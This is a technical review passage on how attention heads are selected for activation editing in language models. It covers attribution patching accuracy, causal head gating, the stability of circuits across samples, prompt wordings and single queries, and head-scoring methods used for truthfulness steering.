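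They argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and that AtP\* is incomplete because it corrects only local curvature. On Pythia-410M, AtP\* lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. AtP\* has no official code, so they reimplemented it, and the comparison depends on how they interpreted the method.

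The errors are larger for the heads with the largest measured effects. The table gives the average error for the top five, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt swaps the names.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
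|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the change in activations was too large for a second-order formula. The results on factual tasks are more worrying for anyone who wants to fix false answers, because errors start above 50% and the correction removes only a small part of them.

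Curvature may not explain all of that. Integrated gradients computed separately for each head should approach the exact effect as steps are added, but with ten steps the error was still 40.6% on the factual task with Gemma-2-2B. Either ten steps are far too few or something else contributes to the measured error. The factual prompts also test factual recall only roughly, because the corruption replaces the third token with a random one, whatever that token is.

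### How well the rankings agree

Saliency can identify the right heads to edit if it ranks their effects correctly, even if it mispredicts the size of those effects. Zhang and Wang compare the predicted and measured rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of head pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered oppositely. τ ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on names to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts. Ignoring ties, the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs in the first case and 86% in the second, while a random ranking would agree on half. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in this comparison, scored 0.41 on names.

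The second-order correction hardly changed these figures, raising the lowest from 0.350 to 0.352 and the highest from 0.719 to 0.734. But most of the pairs that τ compares consist of two heads that barely matter, so τ is a weak measure of whether the top of the list is right. Zhang and Wang report that the correction helps mostly near the cut-off between selected and unselected heads.

The best example is L4H11, a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated tokens. Activation patching ranks it 7th of 144 heads on the name task, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so selecting the top 20 heads by that estimate would leave it out. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The error on L4H11 is serious, but attribution patching still found 95% of the heads in activation patching's top 20, and the correction found all of them.

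Attribution patching identifies the most influential heads much less accurately on factual prompts than on the name task. On the name task, the five heads it ranked highest in GPT-2 included, on average, 88% of the five with the largest measured effects. On factual prompts, the overlap was 31% for Pythia-410M, 47% for Gemma-2-2B and 46% for Llama-3.1-8B. An edit based on one of these factual-prompt rankings would make about half or more of its changes in heads outside the measured top five. Editing those heads could still work well, but the patching results give no particular reason to expect it.

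The second-order term can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates. Zhang and Wang divide the absolute value of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate, and flag a component if the ratio exceeds 0.3. For L4H11 the ratio is 1.32. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those it flagged were that far off. The false alarms do little harm if the next step is to patch the flagged heads, since patching measures each head's effect directly.

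### Predicting what happens when a head does more

The comparisons with patching measure how well gradients predict the effect of replacing a head's output. Maka and colleagues ask whether gradients predict which heads improve the model when strengthened, which is closer to what someone editing the model wants to know.

Their task is translation that depends on earlier sentences. For example, to translate the English "it" into German, a model has to pick a pronoun whose gender matches a noun that may have appeared a sentence or more earlier. They give the model several translations that differ in one word and count it as correct if it assigns the highest probability to the right one. They test each head on ten relations, such as the one between the pronoun and that noun. For each relation, they force the head to put 99% of its attention on the relevant word, then measure the change in accuracy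 over the whole dataset. This takes 3,840 evaluations for EuroLLM 1.7B.

The gradient is meant to predict those changes without running them. They use the loss

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; \max_i P(\text{wrong}_i) - P(\text{right})\bigr),$$

which is zero whenever the model already prefers the right word, so only its mistakes contribute. They differentiate this loss with respect to the attention weights, as Katz and Wolf did, and not with respect to the head output. A head and relation get a high score if more attention to that word would lower the loss, averaged over the dataset.

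The table compares these scores with the measured changes on English-to-German pronouns. The rank correlations are Spearman's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Average precision measures how well the gradient ranks pairs with a clear gain in accuracy above the rest, and equals 1 if all those pairs come first.

| Model | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, pairs that raised accuracy | Average precision |
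|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| EuroLLM 9B (five relations) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The gradient is a weak predictor over all pairs. It does better among the pairs that raised accuracy, but those can be identified only after running the experiment, so that column overstates how useful the gradient is in advance. Maka and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because forcing 99% of a head's attention onto one word removes attention from every other word, and the harm depends on what the head was attending to before. The gradient for the target word contains little information about that.

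Average precision is a fairer measure of practical value, and the gradient does reasonably well on it. In three further tests, another loss did better on at least one measure, but every pair with a clear gain still ranked in the top 1%. The gradient therefore works well as a filter but not as a substitute for measurement, so Maka and colleagues measure only the top 3% of pairs. For EuroLLM 9B, this reduced the work on one dataset from 5,824 GPU hours to 175.

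These results depend almost entirely on the choice of loss. With the ordinary loss, the negative log-probability of the right word, average precision on EuroLLM 1.7B was 0.005 instead of 0.54. As with the city names earlier, a head that raises every option equally also scores well under the ordinary loss. A head's average attention to the relevant word was also a poor predictor of the change in accuracy, with a linear correlation of 0.05 on the same model.

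The gradient was also much less reliable on single examples than on the dataset. As Maka and colleagues raised a head's attention from 1% to 99%, its gradient on individual examples often changed sign, while the sum over examples moved steadily in one direction. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing heads from one query's gradient.

Finally, they fine-tuned single heads to pay more attention to the relevant word on their own, in four runs covering three heads. The best run kept 2.7 of the 2.8 percentage points gained by forcing the attention, and the worst kept 1.0 of 3.6. General translation quality hardly changed. A gain under intervention is therefore good evidence that a head can help, but it may not predict how much of that gain a permanent edit will keep.

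### Learning the gates

All these scores start from the unedited model and change one head at a time. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a method that changes all the heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, as Michel and colleagues did. They measured the slope with every gate at 1, while this method keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find gate values at which the model does the task well.

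Many heads hardly affect a given task, so the task alone doesn't determine how open their gates should be. The method therefore fits the gates twice, once with a slight bias towards open gates ($G^{+}$) and once with a slight bias towards closed ones ($G^{-}$). A head helps with the task if its gate stays open in $G^{-}$, and does harm if its gate closes in $G^{+}$. If the gate is open in $G^{+}$ and closed in $G^{-}$, the head is irrelevant.

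| Role | $G^{+}$ | $G^{-}$ | Score | Predicted effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^{-}$ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^{+}$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^{+}(1-G^{-})$ | no change |

A head with $G^{+} = 0.9$ and $G^{-} = 0.1$, for example, scores 0.1 as facilitating, 0.1 as interfering and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as irrelevant.

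Training the gates takes many steps, while a gate score takes one backward pass. But trained gates can move all the way from 1 to 0, so the method isn't limited to small changes, and they move together, so it accounts for how heads depend on one another. It also separates harmful heads from helpful ones, which a ranking by absolute gradient does not. The harmful heads may be the most useful group for correcting errors, since the obvious edit is to turn them down.

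*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the same pair of fits to confident mistakes, and treats heads that stay open under pressure to close as necessary for the task. This claim is too strong if the model has backup heads. In the earlier example, A contributes 2 and B can supply 1.8 in its absence. Under pressure to close gates, the best solution keeps A open and closes B. A then counts as facilitating, although removing it alone from the full model would lower the target by only 0.2. If A and B were exact substitutes, chance could determine which one stayed open. The closing pressure finds a small set of heads that are sufficient together, but a head in that set may not be necessary on its own.

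The gates also never go above 1, so they measure only the effect of turning a head down, not of turning it up or adding a steering vector to its output. A facilitating head might therefore not be beneficial in Maka and colleagues' sense.

### Measuring the effect before relying on it

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts most of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to linear attention, which is more efficient on long texts because it compresses everything earlier into a summary of fixed size. Heads that look up exact details need to keep full attention, so choosing the wrong heads to convert damages the model.

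They don't use gradients for this. They measure each head's effect by activation patching, on pairs of prompts that differ only in the correct answer, such as one number in place of another of the same length. The score is the share of the total difference that one head accounts for:

$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and corrupting one head lowers the clean value to 3, that head scores 1/8.

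Tan and colleagues hold the outputs of all later attention at their clean values while they patch, so backup heads can't compensate. In the example with A and B, A would then score its full 2 instead of 0.2. But this also blocks a head's legitimate influence through later heads, so a head that works only through them would score near zero.

They find those heads in a separate step. Once they have the heads that affect the output directly, they put each earlier head's corrupted signal into only the inputs of these direct heads and measure how far the answer's score drops. They then repeat the search from the newly found heads. For retrieval from long texts, new contributions vanish after about two rounds.

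The converted model is some evidence that the selection works, because with full attention in only one head out of eight, it matches the long-context performance of a design that keeps full attention in one layer out of four. But the conversion also retrains the model, which may let the remaining heads take over lost functions, and the two designs differ in more than the choice of heads. The result therefore supports the selection as a whole but does not show that any particular head is necessary.

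A more direct check on a shortlist for editing would be a group knockout, which removes all the selected heads at once, without retraining, and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. This would reveal the effect of listed heads that back each other up, which removing heads one at a time would miss. Necessary heads aren't always the ones worth strengthening, so a second test would apply the intended edit to both groups at the same strength and check whether editing the selected heads improves the answers more.

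## Do the same heads come out across samples, wordings and queries?

Editing a fixed set of heads makes sense only if gradient saliency selects roughly the same heads on other data. If new examples from the same distribution give different heads, the dataset was too small or the scores were too noisy. If rewording the same questions changes the heads, an edit prepared on one phrasing may fail on another. If different questions of the same kind depend on different heads, no fixed set will work for all of them.

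Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call the first two resampling variance and rephrasing variance. Their third term, sample-wise variance, means that one selection of components can account well for the model's behaviour on some questions and badly on others, which is narrower than the third case. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) measures stability between copies of a model trained from different random seeds, which matters little to someone editing a single model.

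### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two selections $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose two samples each give a list of 48 heads, and 32 heads are on both lists. The lists contain 64 different heads in total, so the index is 32/64 = 0.5, even though each list shares two thirds of its heads with the other. Two random lists of 48 from LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads would share about two heads and have an index of about 0.02.

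Most studies of stability compare edges instead of heads. An edge is a connection through which one component's output feeds into another, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but only 144 heads. Stability at one level doesn't imply stability at the other. Suppose a head feeds ten later MLP blocks, and its connections to five of them are selected on one sample and its connections to the other five on another. The edge overlap is 0, but the selected head is the same. Now suppose 100 edges, coming from five heads, are selected on both samples, and each sample also yields five more edges, one from each of five heads that aren't selected on the other sample. The edge overlap is 100/110 = 0.91, but the head overlap is only 5/15 = 0.33.

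### New samples from the same distribution

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much a circuit changes when the dataset changes. They created 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws examples from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole selection on each dataset with EAP-IG, the version of Hanna and colleagues' integrated gradients that scores edges. The tasks were the name task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a year that must be later than one in the prompt.

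The mean Jaccard index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The mean hides a wide range:

| Model | Names | Verb agreement | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of these eight results reaches it. They also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, based on comparing GPT-2 small with the Llama models, which have about ten times as many parameters.

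That conclusion rests on two model families, both small by current standards. Some of the Llama circuits were also tiny, with only 3 to 12 edges when Méloux and colleagues varied the settings for the instruction-tuned model on the name task. At that size, swapping a couple of edges changes the index a lot. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/9, or 0.56. On names and verb agreement, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66–80% of examples, so much of the measured instability is disagreement between circuits that didn't work well.

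A small core does seem to be stable. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and the method's settings together. Only 464 edges appeared in any circuit, and only a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. One of these was the direct connection from head 9 in layer 9 to the output. For an edit that changes a few dozen heads, this suggests that the top of the list is safer than the bottom, where many components have similar scores and small changes in the data decide which ones are selected.

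Wu and colleagues attribute part of the resampling variance to the scoring formula. Integrated gradients give every slope along the path the same weight, while their alternative, conductance, weights each slope by the change in activation during that step. Suppose the path has $K$ steps, $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$, and $g^k$ is the slope of the target there. The two scores are

$$\text{integrated gradients} = (a^K - a^0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (a^{k+1}-a^k)\, g^k .$$

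For example, an activation might move from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1 on a path of two steps. The target rises with a slope of 2 until the activation reaches 0.9, and is flat afterwards. Integrated gradients give 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Conductance gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, which is the true change in the target.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the target is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as activation patching, whereas integrated gradients may not. A transformer isn't a sum of separate branches, since later layers use the outputs of earlier ones, so they also tested the method on four models, the smallest with at most 160 million parameters and the largest with 2.8 billion. They drew four samples of 1,000 examples and compared the resulting edge sets. The overlap between sets was higher for CEAP, the conductance-based method, than for EAP-IG,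 or about equal, and CEAP's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. Some of the instability therefore comes from the method rather than the model.

There is less evidence about whole heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports the sets of heads selected under several prompt arrangements. In each fixed arrangement, five random seeds gave identical sets, although little may have depended on the seed in those runs. When the arrangement was random, three seeds gave sets of eight, seven and six heads, with pairwise overlaps between 5/9 and 6/7. The sets differed much more between arrangements. The "front" arrangement gave one head and the "back" arrangement gave twelve, with none in common.

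### New wordings of the same question

Méloux and colleagues found that rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with a mean similarity index of 0.799 against 0.561. This doesn't establish that circuits tolerate new wordings better than new samples, because the two conditions seem to differ in more than wording. They didn't reword the verb-agreement prompts, and the circuits from reworded prompts also worked far better. On the name task with Llama-3.2-1B, these circuits disagreed with the full model on 16% of examples, compared with 66% under resampling.

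Wu and colleagues found less consistency when they identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts, written from several templates for the same task. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both used different circuits for different templates on all three tasks. An average over many templates, as in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, can look stable even if no single template uses the averaged circuit.

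The same head can also keep its role while receiving different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier components cause each head to attend where it does, using one forward pass per prompt. On the name task, GPT-2 small's circuits split into two groups according to whether the prompt begins with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". In both groups, head 9 in layer 9 copies the correct name to the output. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and head 9 uses that mark to attend to it. When the correct name comes first, head 9 uses more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by surface wording instead of name order.

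An edit that redirects a head's attention would have to act on different signals in the two formats, but one that adds a vector to the head's output might work in both, because the head does the same job once it has found the name.

Wu and colleagues argue that because circuits depend on the template and a question can take endless forms, no dataset can reveal every circuit that matters, and nobody can be sure how an edit will behave on an unseen template. In one case, they patched a circuit taken from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, but it favoured singular verbs instead. They suggest using the overlap between templates' circuits as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention.

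One reversed example doesn't establish how often edits fail this way, and short synthetic prompts in small models are a narrow basis for a claim about steering in general. Heads for truthfulness edits are also usually chosen using varied questions. But the advice to test an edit on wordings that weren't used to choose the heads seems right. One possible remedy, training models to have few non-zero weights, has not worked so far. Such models tend to have smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues found that their circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did their circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may simply have been reusing the same components for more purposes.

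### Different questions of the same kind

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of fixed head sets, because it scores whole attention heads, along with MLP blocks. It covers six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 inputs, Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. They defined the task circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these selections.

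Consistency here is the share of the components selected for each input that belong to the task circuit. If 17 of an input's 20 selected components are in the task circuit, the share is 85%. The median over models and tasks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve the total attribution from layer to layer. However, the threshold for the task circuit is lenient, since a component needs to be selected for only half of the inputs. When a component had to be selected for every input, the mean share under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%.

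These figures combine heads with MLP blocks, and the MLP blocks may account for much of the consistency. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the task circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. Two random picks of 23 from the 26 MLP blocks would share 88% on average, so circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks would overlap heavily even by chance. The result for Gemma therefore provides almost no information about heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks made up at most 41% of a circuit, so heads had more influence on the figures.

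The consistency nearly disappears at the level of individual neurons. When Li and Subramani scored the neurons inside the MLP blocks, the median share fell to 3.9% with EAP-IG. A model can use the same block on every question but different neurons within it. The same might happen inside attention heads, where a head's output can carry several kinds of information in different directions.

A component that recurs on every question in one task may also recur on every other task, so recurrence alone doesn't make it worth editing for that task. Li and Subramani tested this by zeroing a task's components and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing another task's components. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Under relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. For circuits made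 of neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively, so the neurons that did recur were much more specific to their task.

The overlap between tasks explains the small gap for components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for circuits found by the two scoring methods on the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

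A head can rank high on every truthfulness question because nearly everything the model does depends on it. Turning such a head off would probably do broad damage. Adding a steering vector is less drastic, and Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to this kind of edit. It would be sensible to score the heads on unrelated tasks too, and to look closely at any that rank high on all of them.

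### One circuit, uneven results

A well-chosen set of components may still work much better on some prompts than on others. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the best-known circuit for the name task reproduces GPT-2 small's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores far above 100% on some prompts offset scores below zero on others.

Wu and colleagues argue that most of this sample-wise variance is harmless. They start from faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit recovers. Let $Q$ be the change in the target when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one. Their error measure, unfaithfulness, is

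$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| .$$

If the model's value is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4, the gap is 0.1 and $U$ is 0.2. If the model's value is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the gap is still 0.1, but $U$ is 10. The extreme scores in the experiments mostly came from questions where the model's own response was close to zero, as in the second example. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on questions with a strong response. Finding a separate circuit for each question didn't eliminate the extreme scores, so averaging over questions wasn't the main cause.

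This is a good defence of the circuits, but it may not reassure someone who wants to correct errors. A near-zero response means the model hardly reacts to the part of the prompt that should decide the answer, which could plausibly cause mistakes. Wu and colleagues also found that importance spreads over more edges on these questions, so a fixed number of top edges captures a smaller share of the total. If the same is true of heads, a short list of heads could work worst on some of the questions that most need an edit.

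### What averaging assumes

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that averaging scores over a dataset assumes the model handles every example by the same mechanism. The usual procedure doesn't check this assumption and returns one circuit whether or not the assumption is true.

They demonstrated the problem by deliberately mixing addition with a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, where 1 means full recovery of the model's behaviour. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so a reader could not tell from its scores that it combined two mechanisms. Of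 its edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither.

A fixed set of heads chosen from such a mixture would include some that matter only for certain queries, and would edit them on every query. Averaging can also exclude heads that matter for only a few queries. Suppose a head scores 1 on the 10% of queries that depend on it and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.1, so a head that scores 0.2 on every query ranks above it. A fixed set might therefore leave out the first head even if a particular misconception depends on it.

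Rai and colleagues then asked whether this happens within a single task. They wrote variants that kept the task but changed its syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each, and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each circuit worked on the other's examples in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise level estimated by bootstrapping the test examples. This margin accounts for chance variation in the test examples but not in which circuit was selected, so some failures could still reflect unstable selection.

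The results on position are less likely to be due to chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The edge overlap between circuits was 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell with distance, to 0.41 between the first and the eighth. Random errors in the scores wouldn't produce such a steady decline.

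Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the examples before averaging. They record which edges score highly on each example, cluster examples with similar patterns, and find one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, 87–100% of examples landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. Four of the seven then showed a clear division, with each cluster's circuit working on its own variant. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split. The method scores edges rather than heads. For these tests, they also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which nobody would know for a collection of ordinary questions.

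### A circuit for one prompt

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the edges behind the model's answer to a single prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. With 1,000 edges on the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits chosen for single queries recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. If edge scores were accurate, a circuit chosen for one query should fit that query at least as well as the dataset's circuit does. Wu and Barez attribute the gap to errors in the gradient, which average out over a dataset, and to interactions between edges, which scoring one edge at a time ignores.

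Their solution is to generate nine paraphrases of the query, score the edges on each, build ten circuits, and keep the one that works best on the original query. They judge it by

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{circuit}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\, 1\right).$$

If the full model scores 0.9, the corrupted prompt 0.1 and the circuit 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The cap stops a query with a tiny denominator from dominating an average, but a small absolute error can still give such a query a score of 0.

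On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored about 0.6. Circuits chosen from the original query alone needed 51.7% of the edges to reach the same level. Averaging the scores over the query and its paraphrases didn't help, so the gain came from trying ten circuits and keeping the best.

Picking the best of ten raises the score even if the candidates differ only by luck, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the winner is the circuit the model uses. Wu and Barez also found that, for one query on the name task, 66 of 500 edges appeared in every circuit they compared, far more than expected by chance. The "paraphrases" for this task were other questions from the same dataset, so these shared edges aren't specific to the query. In another experiment, they tried to reduce gender bias in GPT-2 small by removing gender-related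 features from the best and the worst circuit for each of 32 prompts. Removing them from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 on the logit scale, compared with 0.23 for the worst. A selection that fits the query better can therefore make an intervention more effective, at least for edges and features in a very small model.

### Real differences or noise?

Most of these results fit two explanations. The selected heads may vary because the model uses different components for different queries, which would favour selecting heads for each query. Or the model may use much the same components for every query, and errors in the scores make them look different, which would favour averaging over more data.

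"Noise" here means error in the linear estimate that varies from prompt to prompt in ways unrelated to the component's true effect. The gradient itself isn't random, so scoring the same prompt twice gives the same result. To tell this noise from real differences in effect between prompts, one has to measure the true effects by patching each component on each prompt.

Méloux and colleagues examined the edges of GPT-2 small and found evidence of both real variation across inputs and error in the gradient estimate. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often close to half its mean, so the importance of edges does vary. For the plain gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the gradient's error were independent of the true effect and left the mean unchanged, a rise in the ratio of standard deviation to mean from 0.5 to 1 would imply that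 three quarters of the variance was error. The gradient also lowered the means, so this figure is only rough, but it suggests that a ranking from one query would reflect error more than real differences.

Averaging over queries removes much of this error. If a head's score has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average over 100 independent queries has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. A fixed set of heads can therefore be chosen from fairly reliable averages, though heads near the cut-off can still change places. Choosing heads separately for each query relies on single estimates, which carry the full error. Wu and Barez's poor results with single-query circuits are consistent with this.

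The evidence that circuits really differ is strongest where the variation follows a pattern that errors are unlikely to produce. Circuits group by template, change steadily with an object's position in a list, and fail to work on each other's examples. The different features feeding head 9 in Franco and colleagues' traces also suggest real differences. But errors in the gradient could also depend on the template, so clustering by gradient scores alone is weaker evidence than a circuit failing on another circuit's examples.

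The results suggest that differences between formats are largely real, and that much of the variation between single queries in the same format is noise. This favours averaging scores within each group of similar queries and choosing one head set per group, rather than one per query or one for all queries. None of these studies tests this approach for editing attention heads. Exact measurement would take much less compute for heads than for edges, because a model has far fewer heads.

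A third possible explanation is that different sets of heads are equally good for editing, so two samples could give different lists even without noise or differences between queries. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that one task in one model can have several sparse circuits that share few components and can each reproduce the model's behaviour. The method finds them by penalising overlap with earlier circuits, so it shows that alternatives exist, but not that ordinary scoring would find a different one each time. If heads have such alternatives too, a low Jaccard index between two lists wouldn't show that either was wrong.

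## How do the ways of choosing one fixed set of heads compare?

Head scores averaged over many queries are more reliable than scores from a single query, and most activation edits use one fixed set of heads for every input. ITI picks its set by probe accuracy, which measures how well a head's output separates true answers from false ones but not whether the head affects the model's answer. Later methods replace the probe with gradients, trained scales, patching or a non-linear classifier. Several have large reported gains over ITI, but some of those methods change more than the choice of heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from that choice.

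### Gradients, trained scales and gates

In *QSE*, Liao, Wang and Yu (2025) explicitly use gradients to choose heads. They criticise earlier work for choosing heads by "generalized criteria" and for using editing strengths that ignore the query. Their method first uses "a gradient-based optimization process" to find the heads that matter for factual answers, then reads the query and sets a strength for each of those heads. Only the second step is described as depending on the query, so the head set appears to be fixed, unlike in QRAE, where Liao and colleagues adapt the routing of heads to the query. The description of the first step could mean either of two rather different scores, a gradient taken from the unedited model, like the gate score, or weights trained by gradient descent over many steps.

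On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, QSE beats its baseline by 21.3% on True\*Info. The abstract doesn't name the baseline or specify whether the gain is relative. If the baseline were 50%, QSE would score 60.7% with a relative gain, or 71.3% with a gain in percentage points. The gain reflects both the choice of heads and the adaptive strength, so it doesn't show that gradients chose better heads than a probe would have.

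LoFiT, by Yin and colleagues, ranks heads by how much its trained scaling factors change. Write $1 + a_k$ for the factor on coordinate $z_k$. A head's score is then the norm of its $a_k$, which is closely related to the gate score. If each $a_k$ starts at zero and training takes a single plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on one example, then

$$a_k = -\eta\, z_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}.$$

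The gate score adds up these same products over the coordinates, so positive and negative ones can cancel, which can't happen in the norm. For $z = (1, 1)$ and a gradient of $(0.5, -0.5)$, the gate score is 0, while the norm of the products is 0.71. Full training takes many steps and changes all the heads together, so the final ranking may be quite different from the ranking at the first step.

JoLA, from *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025), merges LoFiT's two stages of choosing heads and training vectors. It trains each head's edit together with a gate on that edit, and a penalty closes most of the gates. An open gate means that editing the head helps, which is more relevant to choosing heads to edit than an open gate in Causal Head Gating. That method gates the head's existing output, so an open gate means that the model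 relies on the head. However, JoLA's gates depend on the vectors trained with them, so the heads it chooses may not suit a difference-of-means vector.

*Sparse Activation Control* (2024) chooses heads by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value from another prompt but lets the change affect the model's answer only through selected routes. The method is meant to control several behaviours at once by using separate heads for each. Like activation patching, path patching needs extra forward passes for every head.

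### REAL's discrete codes

Zhan and colleagues keep ITI's general approach but replace the linear probe. Their method, REAL, first appeared in June 2025 under the name DEAL. For each head, they train a small autoencoder, a network that compresses the head's output and reconstructs it. The encoder turns the output at the last token into a short vector and splits that vector into eight segments. It replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 learned codes, so the head's output becomes a sequence of eight code numbers. The training rewards both accurate reconstruction and similar codes for answers with the same label, true or false.

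A second small network then learns which code sequences are typical of truthful answers. Zhan and colleagues use it to assign a probability to the codes of held-out answers, and score the head by how well those probabilities separate the two groups:

$$s = P\bigl(p(\kappa^{+}) > p(\kappa^{-})\bigr).$$

Here $\kappa^{+}$ and $\kappa^{-}$ are the codes of a randomly chosen truthful answer and a randomly chosen untruthful one. A score of 0.5 means the head gives no useful information, and 1 means it separates the answers perfectly. REAL edits the heads with the highest scores and multiplies each head's editing strength by $s/s_{\max}$. If the best head scores 0.90, a head that scores 0.72 gets 80% of the full strength.

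Zhan and colleagues call this causal attribution, but the score uses only the head's output and the labels, so deleting every later layer would leave it unchanged, as with ITI's probe. REAL is a non-linear probe that can detect patterns a linear one misses. In Llama2-7B, for example, its highest- and lowest-ranked heads looked about equally uninformative in a two-dimensional plot of their raw outputs. After encoding, the true and false answers separated clearly for the highest-ranked head but not for the lowest-ranked one.

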